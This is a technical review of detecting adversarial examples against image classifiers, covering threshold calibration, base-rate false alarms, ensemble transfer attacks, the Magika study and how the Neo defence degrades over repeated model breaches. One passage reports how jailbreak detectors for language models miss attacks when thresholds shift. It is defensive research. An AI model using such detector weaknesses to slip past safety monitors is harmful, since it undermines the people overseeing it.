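Yun and colleagues measured this variation for their detector. They set aside 5,000 clean CIFAR10 images for calibration and another 5,000 for evaluation. For each sample size below, they drew 100 calibration sets and measured the resulting false-positive rates.

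| Clean inputs for calibration | Standard deviation by the formula | Measured false-positive rate, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 5.3% ± 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.97 points | 5.5% ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 5.3% ± 0.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.44 points | 5.5% ± 0.3 |

The measurements fit the formula well for small sets. For larger sets the spread is narrower than predicted, probably because all the sets came from the same 5,000 images and therefore overlapped. The averages are slightly above 5%, but every row uses the same evaluation images, so this could be chance. With all 5,000 calibration images, the false-positive rate was 5.58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.98% to 6.25%.

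SAEgis may also miss its 2% false-positive target, because its threshold is based on only 100 clean images. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* presents 2% as an upper limit, but that limit holds only for those 100 images.

Both the tutorial and Bista and colleagues recommend about 1,000 clean inputs. The tutorial bases its advice on an example with a 10% error rate, and stricter targets need more data. How closely the false-positive rate matches its target depends mainly on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. With 25 scores above it, the rate's standard deviation is about a fifth of the target. Getting 25 takes 500 clean inputs for a 5% target, 2,500 for 1% and 25,000 for 0.1%. With 1,000 inputs and a 0.1% target,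 the threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single odd picture can determine it.

Some owners have too little data to set a strict false-positive target. Holding back 2,500 images for a 1% target would take a quarter of the skin-lesion dataset HAM10000, and the owner needs most of the images for training.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 5% produces many false alarms at a busy service, because it applies to every clean input and clean inputs far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service processes a million inputs a day, and one in 10,000 is an adversarial example that fools the new version. That makes 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. A filter with a detection rate of 99% catches 99 of the attacks, but it also flags about 50,000 clean inputs.

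| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9.0% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten out of eleven alarms are false. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the share of attacks in the traffic. A better detection rate hardly helps, because catching every attack would add only one true alarm a day. The table also assumes that the detection rate stays at 99% as the threshold rises, which favors the filter.

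*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that look for break-ins in computer logs. The fallacy is to judge a test result without considering the base rate, which is how common the thing being tested for is. In the paper's first example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

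Axelsson then considered a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to have stopped paying attention by that point. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for intrusion detection still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, far above the rate Axelsson's example requires. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among the common pitfalls of research in the field.

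The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and attacks may be much more common just after a theft. If one input in 100 were adversarial, the filter would catch 9,900 attacks a day and raise 49,500 false alarms at a 5% rate, so about one alarm in six would be real. A clinic that checks 200 images a day would get about ten false alarms at the same rate, which a member of staff could review, but a service with a million inputs a day would need a large department to review about 50,000.

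The best false-positive rate depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues calculated the share of all inputs that a classifier and its detector together handle correctly. When one input in 1,000 was adversarial, the share was 91.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 88.5% at 5%. When half the inputs were adversarial, the 5% rate did better, with a share of 90.0% compared with 81.6% at 1%. This calculation counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. An owner who considers a missed attack a hundred times worse would accept more false alarms.

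For Neo after one breach, the choice is easier. In the example with a million inputs, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% prevents about 40,000 false alarms a day. Neo's lowest detection rate is 99.3% at the 5% setting and 98.9% at the 1% setting, so the filter would miss one more attack every two or three days. Few owners would then prefer the 5% setting, although Shan and colleagues use it for their main results. A stricter rate becomes a greater disadvantage as more versions leak, because it reduces the number of breaches the system can survive.

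### When the traffic changes

The false-positive guarantee assumes the calibration inputs and later clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Users can break this assumption without any attack, for example by buying new cameras or sending more compressed pictures.

Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector for a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary CIFAR10 images, then tested it on clean images altered in five ways. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% for changes in brightness (5.2%) and contrast (4.7%) and rose slightly to 6.5% for blur, but it reached 35% for random noise and 79% for pixelation. When they recalibrated the detector for each alteration, using images altered in the same way, all five rates were between 4.5% and 5.4%.

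Even if only a tenth of a service's clean images became pixelated, this detector's overall false-positive rate would rise to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 79%, or about 12%. Bista and colleagues give a general upper limit of α + ε on the false-positive rate, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new clean traffic, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. When a tenth of the traffic changes, ε is at most 0.1, so the rate cannot exceed 15%.

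In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how well thresholds carry over from curated data to real users. They studied five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse to produce. Four detectors use signals from inside the language model, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages.

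Most of the thresholds failed to hold the false-positive rate at its target. On ToxicChat, the rate for one detector, MTK, was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%. Calibrating on only 200 prompts can raise the rate by chance, but the researchers estimated that chance would rarely push it above about 9%, and most combinations on ToxicChat were above that. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of data was a bigger problem than the amount.

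Recalibration on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered the detection rate, which had depended partly on a threshold that was too low. For the language model Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak dropped from 97% to 57%. For Llama-3, the average dropped from 93% to 74%, and the rate for one kind of jailbreak was only 0.2%.

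The study takes its title from AUROC, a common measure of detectors that gives the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. For the jailbreak that MTK almost always missed on Llama-3, the AUROC was a seemingly good 0.92. The attacks scored higher than most clean prompts, but not high enough to reach the threshold. Small calibration errors can also have large effects in such cases. When the same kind of jailbreak targeted Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the attempts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. When a threshold is based on a few hundred inputs, chance alone can easily shift the false-positive rate by two points.

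These detectors work on text, and none of them compares a stolen model with its replacement, so the figures do not predict Neo's performance. The attackers in the study also used published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector. An attacker who has stolen Neo's earlier filters knows how they work and may do better than those in the study.

A change in traffic could raise Neo's scores on clean inputs or leave them low. Blur may raise the loss on every version by about the same amount, which would keep the differences small. But Neo deliberately makes its versions differ on inputs unlike the usual clean ones, so the versions may disagree on unfamiliar pictures. The CIFAR10 test found clean scores below 0.5, but it used pictures from the same collection, so it does not show how the scores would change on different traffic.

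A threshold can also meet the target false-positive rate overall but exceed it for some users. If the filter flags 41% of clean pictures from one type of camera and 1% of all others, and a tenth of the clean pictures come from that camera, the overall rate is 5%. The tutorial's remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which requires several hundred clean inputs from each.

The owner can recalibrate the threshold on recent traffic to keep up with gradual changes. Because attacks are usually rare, the share of inputs the filter flags is close to the false-positive rate, and the owner of a busy service would notice within minutes if that share rose from 5% to 12%. But a wave of attacks could cause the same rise, so the owner has to examine some of the flagged inputs before changing the threshold.

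Recent traffic may also contain unnoticed attacks, and Bista and colleagues warn that attackers could contaminate the calibration data on purpose. Suppose the target false-positive rate is 1%, and attacks that score higher than any clean input make up 2% of the calibration data. The threshold then falls in the middle of the attack scores, and about half of similar attacks go undetected. To reach that 2% share, an attacker would have to send 20,000 attacks a day to a service that receives a million inputs daily, but only four to a clinic that receives 200.

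## Why does each further model help the attacker?

Recalibration keeps the false-positive rate steady after each breach, but the attacks still improve. An attacker with several stolen versions can look for a change to the image that fools all of them. Such a change is more likely to fool the next version too. It also fits each stolen version less closely, so the filter has a smaller gap to detect.

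### Attacking several models at once

In an ensemble attack, an attacker who holds T models, f₁ to f_T, looks for the altered input x that minimises the average loss on the chosen wrong label y,

(1/T) × [ℓ(f₁(x), y) + … + ℓ(f_T(x), y)],

while keeping the change to the original image within a budget. Other forms average the models' predicted probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, according to a review of the field, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). In the Neo tests, the attacker always optimises over every breached version together.

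Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a cat to be labelled "dog" and is choosing between two changes. The losses below are invented.

| | Loss on stolen version 1 | Loss on stolen version 2 | Average | Loss on new version 3 | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Change B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The attacker would choose change A if they had only version 1, which it fits almost perfectly. With both versions, they choose change B, which fits version 3 better than change A does and so is more likely to succeed there. Change B also fits version 1 less well, and its score falls below the 0.5 threshold from the earlier example.

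Networks overfit less when they have more training examples, and in an ensemble attack the models play the part of the training examples.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a theorem. The theorem covers attacks that raise the loss on the correct label, and it gives an upper limit on how far an attack falls short of the best possible one, averaged over all models of a given kind. For N models, this limit shrinks roughly as 1/√N, but it grows with the statistical dependence between the models. If the models were exact copies, the theorem would set no limit, which makes sense because a second copy gives the attacker no new information.

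They also trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 at a time to attack a larger network, on three datasets of small images. The attacks succeeded more often as they added models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports the same trend for larger networks. Every attack method it compared did better with six models than with four, and better still with eight.

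### A logarithmic law

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the benefit over a much wider range of model counts. They built attacks on random selections from 64 public image classifiers, using 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They tested these attacks on seven other classifiers, with 100 images and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its full range. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label.

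The success rate followed

success = α log T + C.

The slope α depended on the classifier under attack, and classifiers with the same architecture had the same slope. The constant C also varied with the target label and the attack settings. The fit is good, and the mean squared errors that Liu and colleagues report correspond to typical errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points. When the attacker had only a few models, the results depended heavily on which ones they were.

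If the attack's success rate grows logarithmically with the number of models, each doubling of the ensemble raises it by the same amount. Adding a second model therefore helps as much as going from 32 models to 64. Model number k adds about α/k. The table is based on an assumed success rate of 20% with one model and a gain of 10 percentage points per doubling.

| Models held | Success rate | Gain from the latest model |
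|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | |
| 2 | 30% | 10 points |
| 3 | 36% | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 40% | 4.2 points |
| 8 | 50% | 1.9 points |
| 16 | 60% | 0.9 points |
| 64 | 80% | 0.2 points |

Losing an eighth model therefore helps the attacker much less than losing a second. But the gains continue until the success rate approaches 100%, where the law has to break down. Liu and colleagues reached this ceiling when they counted any wrong label as a success, and had to cut the limit on pixel changes to 2/255 to see the trend.

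The law also depends on the attack method. The gradients of 30 unrelated models point in such different directions that they nearly cancel when an attacker simply averages them, and the search stalls. Liu and colleagues saw the steady logarithmic rise only with methods designed to reduce this cancellation. A standard method without this feature also improved with more models, but performed worse.

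### The theorem behind the law

Liu and colleagues motivate their experiments with a theorem. Let x* be the attack with the lowest average loss over all possible models, and x̂ the attack that the attacker finds using T of them. If the T models are drawn independently from one distribution, the distance between x̂ and x* shrinks as 1/√T, like the error of an average. The extra loss of x̂ on a new model shrinks faster, as 1/T, because the average loss is almost flat near its minimum, and moving a distance e from x* raises it only in proportion to e².

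The argument also applies to the gap that Neo's filter measures, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss detection. Because the attacker chose x̂ to suit the T models, it fits them better than x* does, and it fits a new model worse than x* does by about the same amount. The expected gap between the loss on a new model and the average loss on the attacker's models is about twice the extra loss, so it also shrinks as 1/T. If this held from the first model on, the gap would be half as large with two stolen versions as with one, and an eighth as large with eight. Neo's score would fall more slowly, because it uses the largest difference, and any attack fits some stolen versions better than others by chance.

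The theorem does not produce the logarithmic law, which is about success rates rather than losses. Its independence assumption also fails for the models in the experiments. All were trained on ImageNet, and many are closely related: the 64 include eight variants of the RegNet architecture and seven of VGG. The seven targets did not come from the same distribution either, since Liu and colleagues chose them because their architectures differed from those in the ensemble. They accept that the assumption fails and treat the theorem only as a sign that attacks should converge.

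There are other reasons not to rely on the theorem. The proof assumes that the loss is flat at x*, but an attack with a tight limit on each pixel usually ends up at that limit, where the loss is still falling. For the kind of loss that Neo uses, the theorem predicts an average extra loss of D/2T, where D is the number of values in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the predicted extra loss with 64 models is 1,176, whereas the losses in the experiments lay between 0 and 10. The theorem does not explain why the attacks improve so quickly, probably because models disagree along far fewer directions than an image has values.

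### Retrained models: the Magika study

The 64 classifiers differ from one another much more than Neo's versions do. Magika, a Google model that identifies file types, is a closer comparison. Gmail uses it to send each attachment to a scanner specialised for its type, so a malicious PDF that Magika misidentifies may reach a scanner that cannot recognise it. Google had published Magika's parameters and was running the same ones in Gmail, which gave everyone white-box access without a breach.

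*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that an attacker with this access could fool Magika 90% of the time by changing five bytes of a file. When the altered file also had to remain valid and work as before, it took 13 bytes. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so both changes affect less than 1% of its input.

The Google researchers then tried to protect the private model while keeping the public one. They first retrained with a new random seed, which cut the success of ten-byte attacks to 35%. But an attacker can also train models with new seeds. As the researchers added such models to the attacker's ensemble, the attacks transferred more often, until they succeeded almost as often as a direct attack on the private model. All of these models had the same architecture and learned from similar data, so a larger ensemble helps the attacker even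 when its models share a design.

Most other defences failed in the same way:

- Giving the private model a different architecture reduced transfer, but attackers who trained models of several architectures recovered some of the loss.
- Reading a secret selection of bytes from each file worked well against a single model. Against ensembles of up to 4,096 models, each trained on a different guess at the selection, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.
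- Fine-tuning the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's helped until the attacker trained more models by the same recipe.

Adversarial training failed for a different reason. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded nearly every time.

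Google's deployed defence scrambles the file with a secret key before the model reads it. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that normally repeats such rounds at least ten times. It divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and uses the key to mix the bytes within each block. The model learns from files scrambled with the same key. A change an attacker tunes for one key comes out differently under another, so it loses most of its effect. More rounds would hide the file better but would also hide the patterns the model needs, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried them. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

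In a test of the defence, the attacker had 512 models, each trained with its own key and seed, and built attacks that fooled all of them at once. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes by the model, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

Comparing this result with the earlier figure of 13 bytes for 90% overstates the effect of scrambling. The earlier attacker had the model itself and this one does not, so part of the improvement comes from making the deployed model private. A better comparison is with the unscrambled private models, where large ensembles restored most of the attacker's success, while 512 scrambled models did not.

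Anyone who breaches the server gets the key along with the model and can attack it directly. The owner would then have to choose a new key and train a new model. The attacker would hold models with old keys and face one with a new key, much as in the test with 512 models. The defence might therefore survive a long series of breaches for files, but whether it would work for images is much less certain. The Google researchers suspect that the defence works on files because file types differ so plainly, and they warn that accuracy could suffer on tasks with subtler patterns.

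### Shared weaknesses among defended models

Making every version harder to fool may not solve the owner's problem. Liu and colleagues tested their ensembles on six defended targets, and success again rose with the logarithm of the number of models. Two of the targets were adversarially trained classifiers, and the other four tried to clean the image before classifying it. The full set of undefended classifiers raised success by more than 20% against the adversarially trained targets, by more than 30% against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, and by more than 70% against an older denoiser.

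Attackers can do better still against defended targets by building their attacks on defended models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared nine attacks across 181 models. Against defended CIFAR10 classifiers, the best attack built on undefended models added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate, while the best one built on a defended model added 17.2. Against undefended classifiers, attacks built on undefended models did far better. It mattered only whether the attacker's model and the target were both defended or both undefended, as the robustness of the attacker's defended model made no consistent difference.

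In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found a larger effect. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and tested some of them against each other and against ordinary models.

| Attack built on | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained models appear to be the most vulnerable when the attacker has one too, although the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the limit in the study by Liu and colleagues, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The accuracies also include pictures that the targets would have misclassified without an attack.

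Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why such a test can mislead. A change of 16/255 may damage the picture enough to confuse many models even if they share no weakness. They therefore used a limit of 4/255 and only pictures that every model had classified correctly beforehand. Under these conditions, attacks built on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, and even direct attacks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Adversarially trained models share weaknesses, but few attacks can exploit them at this limit.

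The results were much worse for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Wang and colleagues built attacks through one purifier and tried them against eight others, including blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion models. The attacks succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time and averaged 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary attack that ignored the purifiers. Although the purifiers work in very different ways, they leave many of the same parts of an image open to attack.

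However, all the purifiers in this test protected the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it. The result therefore shows that an owner gains little by replacing only the purifier after a breach. The test did not measure how well the attacks would transfer if the owner also replaced the classifier, as Neo does. Wang and colleagues also leave out detectors, which they do not expect to share weaknesses in the same way.

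### Versions of one model

Neo's versions share an architecture and differ only in their hidden data and the randomness of training. This makes some of the findings above more relevant to repeated breaches and others less relevant.

Collecting varied models helps an attacker who does not know what kind of model the target is, but variety matters less to a thief who has stolen versions 1 to 4, because the same process produced version 5. The stolen models also automatically match version 5's defences, so the owner cannot benefit from the mismatch that Fenaux and colleagues found. A shared architecture alone would not give the thief this advantage. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to attack an adversarially trained one, a standard attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The versions mainly share their training method and data.

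The independence assumption, which fails for the 64 public classifiers, nearly holds for Neo. The owner picks the hidden data at random, so once the task data and the procedure are fixed, all the versions, including the next one, are independent draws from one distribution. The prediction that the gap shrinks as 1/T is therefore better founded here than in the experiments that inspired it, though the theorem's other weaknesses remain. Similar versions also help the attacker, who needs only a small sample to learn what they have in common.

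The logarithmic law is a poor guide to Neo. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, attacks built on a single model could seldom make the target output a chosen label, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the Neo experiments, 86.6% of attacks already transfer when the filter is off, so better transfer can add at most 13.4 points. This would make little difference to the owner, because even if every attack transferred, the filter would have to catch 80% of them to meet the 20% limit, up from 77%. If Neo fails after many breaches, the main cause will be that the attacks no longer fit the stolen versions much better than the new one.

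How quickly that happens also depends on the attack method. The Neo tests used PGD, CW and EAD, which were not designed for large ensembles. These attacks may lose little effectiveness, because the gradients of similarly trained versions probably conflict less than those of 64 unrelated models. If they lose some, a method better suited to ensembles would narrow the gap after fewer breaches than the published results suggest.

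An attacker can also add models without another breach by training them, as the attackers in the Magika study did. In the Neo tests, the thief has only a small share of the task data, which limits this option. A thief who stole the full training set along with the model could train more versions, using hidden data of their own choosing, and the ensemble would then contain more models than there were breaches.

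## How far does detection fall as more versions are breached?

After one breach, Neo's filter caught nearly all the adversarial examples that fooled the new version. After seven, it caught about four in five on CIFAR10, and the eighth breach usually pushed attack success above the 20% limit. With other tasks and attacks, the owner could withstand up to three or four more breaches before attack success passed that limit.

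### The experiment

Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four image tasks of very different sizes.

| Task | Labels | Image size in pixels | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet-18 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-101 |
| Face recognition | 1,283 | 224 × 224 | ResNet-101 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 299 × 299 | Inception ResNet |

To simulate a given number of breaches, they drew that many versions at random from the task's pool of 100 for the attacker, and a different one for the owner to deploy. They recalibrated the filter for each combination of versions and measured how many PGD, CW and EAD attacks it flagged.

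Drawing versions at random suits Neo, because its owner also picks hidden data without regard to what has leaked. But every trial for a task uses the same 100 networks, trained with the same settings, so the spread between trials reflects which versions the attacker got, not the effect of changing the architecture or training method.

### One breach

These are the detection rates after a single breach, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

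| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Skin lesions | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Face recognition | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the lowest detection rate is 98.9%. The AUROC exceeds 0.994 for every task and attack, so the detector almost always gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

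Each rate is an average over 500 inputs, so the difference between 99.8% and 99.6% is one more miss, and the ranking of tasks and attacks in this table means little. The overall level matters more, because many owners may never need a second recovery. Shan and colleagues point out that the host can often find and patch the security hole after a breach, delaying or preventing the next one.

### From one breach to seven

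On CIFAR10, the typical loss difference of PGD attacks fell from 1.62 with one stolen version to 0.60 with seven. The 0.60 figure is close to the range for clean images, which stayed below 0.5 in the single-breach test.

Neo's detection rate fell to 81% at the seventh breach. Shan and colleagues don't name the attack behind this figure, but it is probably PGD, which is the hardest for Neo to detect.

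The loss difference fell more slowly than 1/T, the rate at which the average gap shrinks in Liu and colleagues' theorem when the attacker has T models. At that rate, it would have reached 0.23 by the seventh breach. The fall was probably slower partly because Neo uses the largest difference, not the average. The measured fall is close to 1/√T, which gives 0.61 at seven breaches, but two data points are too few to confirm that rate.

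A typical score of 0.60 is still above any plausible threshold, yet the filter missed 19% of the attacks because scores vary from one attack to the next. A small further drop in the average score would therefore let more attacks through. Suppose the attack scores follow a normal distribution around 0.60 and the threshold is 0.5. A miss rate of 19% then implies a standard deviation of 0.11. If the average fell by another 0.05, detection would drop from 81% to 67%. With a threshold of 0.3 and a correspondingly wider spread, it would drop to 77%. Either way, detection declines well before the typical attack scores like a clean image.

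### Why the gap closes

The theorem for one leaked model suggests why detection falls. It guarantees that an attack that transfers has a loss difference above D(D + 2√γ − 4√γ·p) with probability p, where D is the offset between the two models and √γ is the largest error the attack may have on the leaked one. An attacker who must fool several versions at once accepts a larger error on each, so √γ rises while D stays the same. With D = 3 and p = 0.95, the guaranteed minimum falls quickly as √γ rises.

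| Largest error on the stolen model, √γ | Guaranteed loss difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1.8 |

This is only an illustration, because the theorem does not cover ensemble attacks and uses squared error. The guarantee reaches zero when √γ is about 1.67. Beyond that point, the theorem does not rule out attacks that score like clean inputs.

Even as an illustration, it explains only part of the fall in detection. The theorem assumes that errors on the stolen model are spread evenly between −√γ and √γ. Under that assumption, the average loss difference is D², or 9, in all three rows, and only the lowest scores drop. On CIFAR10, the typical score dropped as well.

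A second stolen version can produce such a drop in the same straight-line example. Suppose version 1's output is always 3 below the new version's and version 2's is always 3 above it. An attack built on version 1 alone can reduce the error there to 0, which leaves an error of 3 on the new version and a loss difference of 9. An attack built on both has its lowest average loss midway between them, where each stolen version has a squared error of 9 and the new version has none. Both loss differences are then −9, so the filter does not flag the attack.

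Real versions will rarely lie so neatly on either side of the next one. But an attacker who averages over more breached versions gets closer to what all versions, including the next one, have in common.

Other defences that give each model its own distinguishing mark have the same problem. Shan and colleagues adapted one called trapdoor, which trains a deliberate weakness into a model so that attacks move towards it and acquire a recognisable signature. With a different trapdoor in each version, this defence survived at most 1.6 breaches on average. Attacks optimised on several versions tend to exploit features the versions share, and so avoid the individual trapdoors.

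Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found a similar effect where a seller gives each buyer a slightly different copy of one model. Each copy contains attractors, which are artificial bumps and holes in the model's output that draw attacks towards them. When eight buyers pooled their copies, the attractors had visibly less influence on their attacks than on those of a lone buyer. The attacks' success rate against another buyer's copy rose linearly with the number of copies pooled. A version of the defence that varies the attractors' strength from input to input held that rate to about 15%, even with many copies. The buyers could only query their copies, and Zhang and colleagues measured attack success, not detection. The results suggest that the benefit of extra copies need not tail off quickly, but that a better design can limit it.

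### How many attacks get through

At the average transfer rate of 86.6%, a miss rate of 19% gives an end-to-end success rate of 0.866 × 0.19, or 16.5%. The table also shows the result if every attack transferred.

| Detection rate | Attack success at 86.6% transfer | Attack success at 100% transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% (CIFAR10, PGD, one breach) | 0.17% | 0.2% |
| 81% (CIFAR10, seven breaches) | 16.5% | 19% |
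| 77% | 19.9% | 23% |
| 70% | 26% | 30% |

Neo counts as having recovered in both of the first two rows, but attacks succeed almost 100 times as often in the second. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 580 attempts to succeed once after the first breach, and six after the seventh.

Staying within the 20% limit requires 77% detection, which is consistent with the NBR of 7.1 that Shan and colleagues report for PGD on CIFAR10. The seventh replacement stays within the limit with 81% detection, but a further drop of four or five points puts the eighth outside it.

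The calculation combines an average transfer rate with a detection rate from a single test. After seven breaches, transfer may well be higher than that average. For versions with randomly chosen hidden data, like Neo's, Ding and colleagues measured transfer above 90% from the third version onwards. The right-hand column shows that if every attack transferred, the seventh replacement would still pass, but by only one percentage point.

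### Breaches recoverable by task and attack

The table gives the average NBR at a false-positive rate of 5%, with the standard deviation across trials.

| Attack | CIFAR10 | Skin lesions | Face recognition | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.1 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 7.5 ± 0.6 |
| CW | 9.1 ± 0.5 | 9.8 ± 0.7 | 10.9 ± 0.7 | 9.6 ± 0.8 |
| EAD | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 9.3 ± 0.5 | 10.0 ± 0.8 | 9.7 ± 1.0 |

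Shan and colleagues give 9.7 instead of 9.1 for CW on CIFAR10 in a separate comparison with other defences. The remaining figures agree.

An owner should plan around the PGD row, because the attacker chooses the method and can avoid those that give the owner two or three extra breaches. The realistic range for the average NBR is then 7.1 to 7.9. If the CIFAR10 results are roughly normally distributed around 7.1, about one trial in five ended with an NBR of six or lower.

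The differences between tasks are small. Shan and colleagues suggest that CIFAR10 comes last because its images are small, which gives an attack less scope to overfit to particular versions. This is plausible, since a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet image here has 268,203. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the skin-lesion and ImageNet tasks have the same NBR under PGD despite their different image sizes, and face recognition does better than both with images no larger than the skin-lesion ones.

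The detection rate after one breach is a poor predictor of NBR. Face recognition has the lowest single-breach detection rate under PGD, at 99.3%, but the highest NBR. An owner who tests a filter against one stolen version learns very little about how it will perform against seven. The owner would do better to train several spare versions and test the filter while treating some of them as stolen.

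### Trading false alarms for breaches

Shan and colleagues repeated the PGD tests at false-positive rates from 0% to 10%. At 0%, Neo survived at least 4.1 breaches on average, and at 4% it survived 7.0.

For a false-alarm rate of 0% on the calibration set, the threshold must be above every clean score in that set, so attack scores fall to the threshold after fewer breaches. Real users would still occasionally set off false alarms, because their pictures can score higher than any in the set.

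To withstand three extra breaches, a busy service could have to handle tens of thousands of false alarms a day, even though it might go years without a fifth breach.

However, the owner does not have to keep the same rate permanently. Neo recalculates its threshold at each recovery, so the owner could start with a rate close to 0% and raise it only when detection approaches the limit. This should not reduce the number of breaches the system can survive, because that number depends on the rate in force when attack success passes 20%. But more attacks would succeed in the meantime. By the fourth breach, a filter set at 0% could be letting through close to 20% of attacks, more than a filter set at 5% would.

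The 1% false-positive rate that suits most owners after the first breach may not suit them after later ones, since even a modest loss of detection matters to an owner with a strict limit on attack success. An owner who can tolerate only 5% attack success needs to catch about 94% of the attacks that transfer. On CIFAR10, detection falls below 94% between the first breach and the seventh, even with a 5% false-positive rate.

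### Why stronger attacks are easier to catch

Neo survives about two more breaches against CW and EAD than against PGD, even though Shan and colleagues consider PGD the weakest of the three attacks. Most defences do worse against stronger attacks. The researchers attribute Neo's result to overfitting, since CW and EAD also left larger loss differences than PGD after a single breach.

They also varied the strength of PGD. The NBR rose as they allowed larger changes to each pixel. A tight limit on these changes can stop the search before it reaches a local minimum of the loss, which leaves the attack less closely fitted to the stolen versions.

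Their other test of strength, which varied the number of optimisation steps, gives much weaker support. Increasing the steps from 10 to 100 raised the NBR by only 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the task, which is less than the standard deviation between trials. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, single-step attacks, the weakest of all, had the highest NBR (7.3 and 7.7). Those attacks probably transferred less often, which also keeps end-to-end success down.

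Transfer could account for some of the advantage against CW and EAD too. Ding and colleagues found that PGD transferred best of the three attacks. If CW transferred only 60% of the time, the filter would need to catch 67% of the successful attacks, instead of 77%, to stay within the 20% limit. The NBR would then be higher even if the filter were no better at recognising CW. NBR combines transfer and detection, so the table does not separate their contributions.

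Earlier work on other detectors gives mixed support for the general idea. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) tests a statistical method for detecting adversarial examples against attacks of different strengths. The researchers weakened an attack by keeping each part of the change to the input with a certain probability and setting the rest to zero. Stronger attacks fooled the classifier more often, but the detection rate also rose, enough to offset the extra errors.

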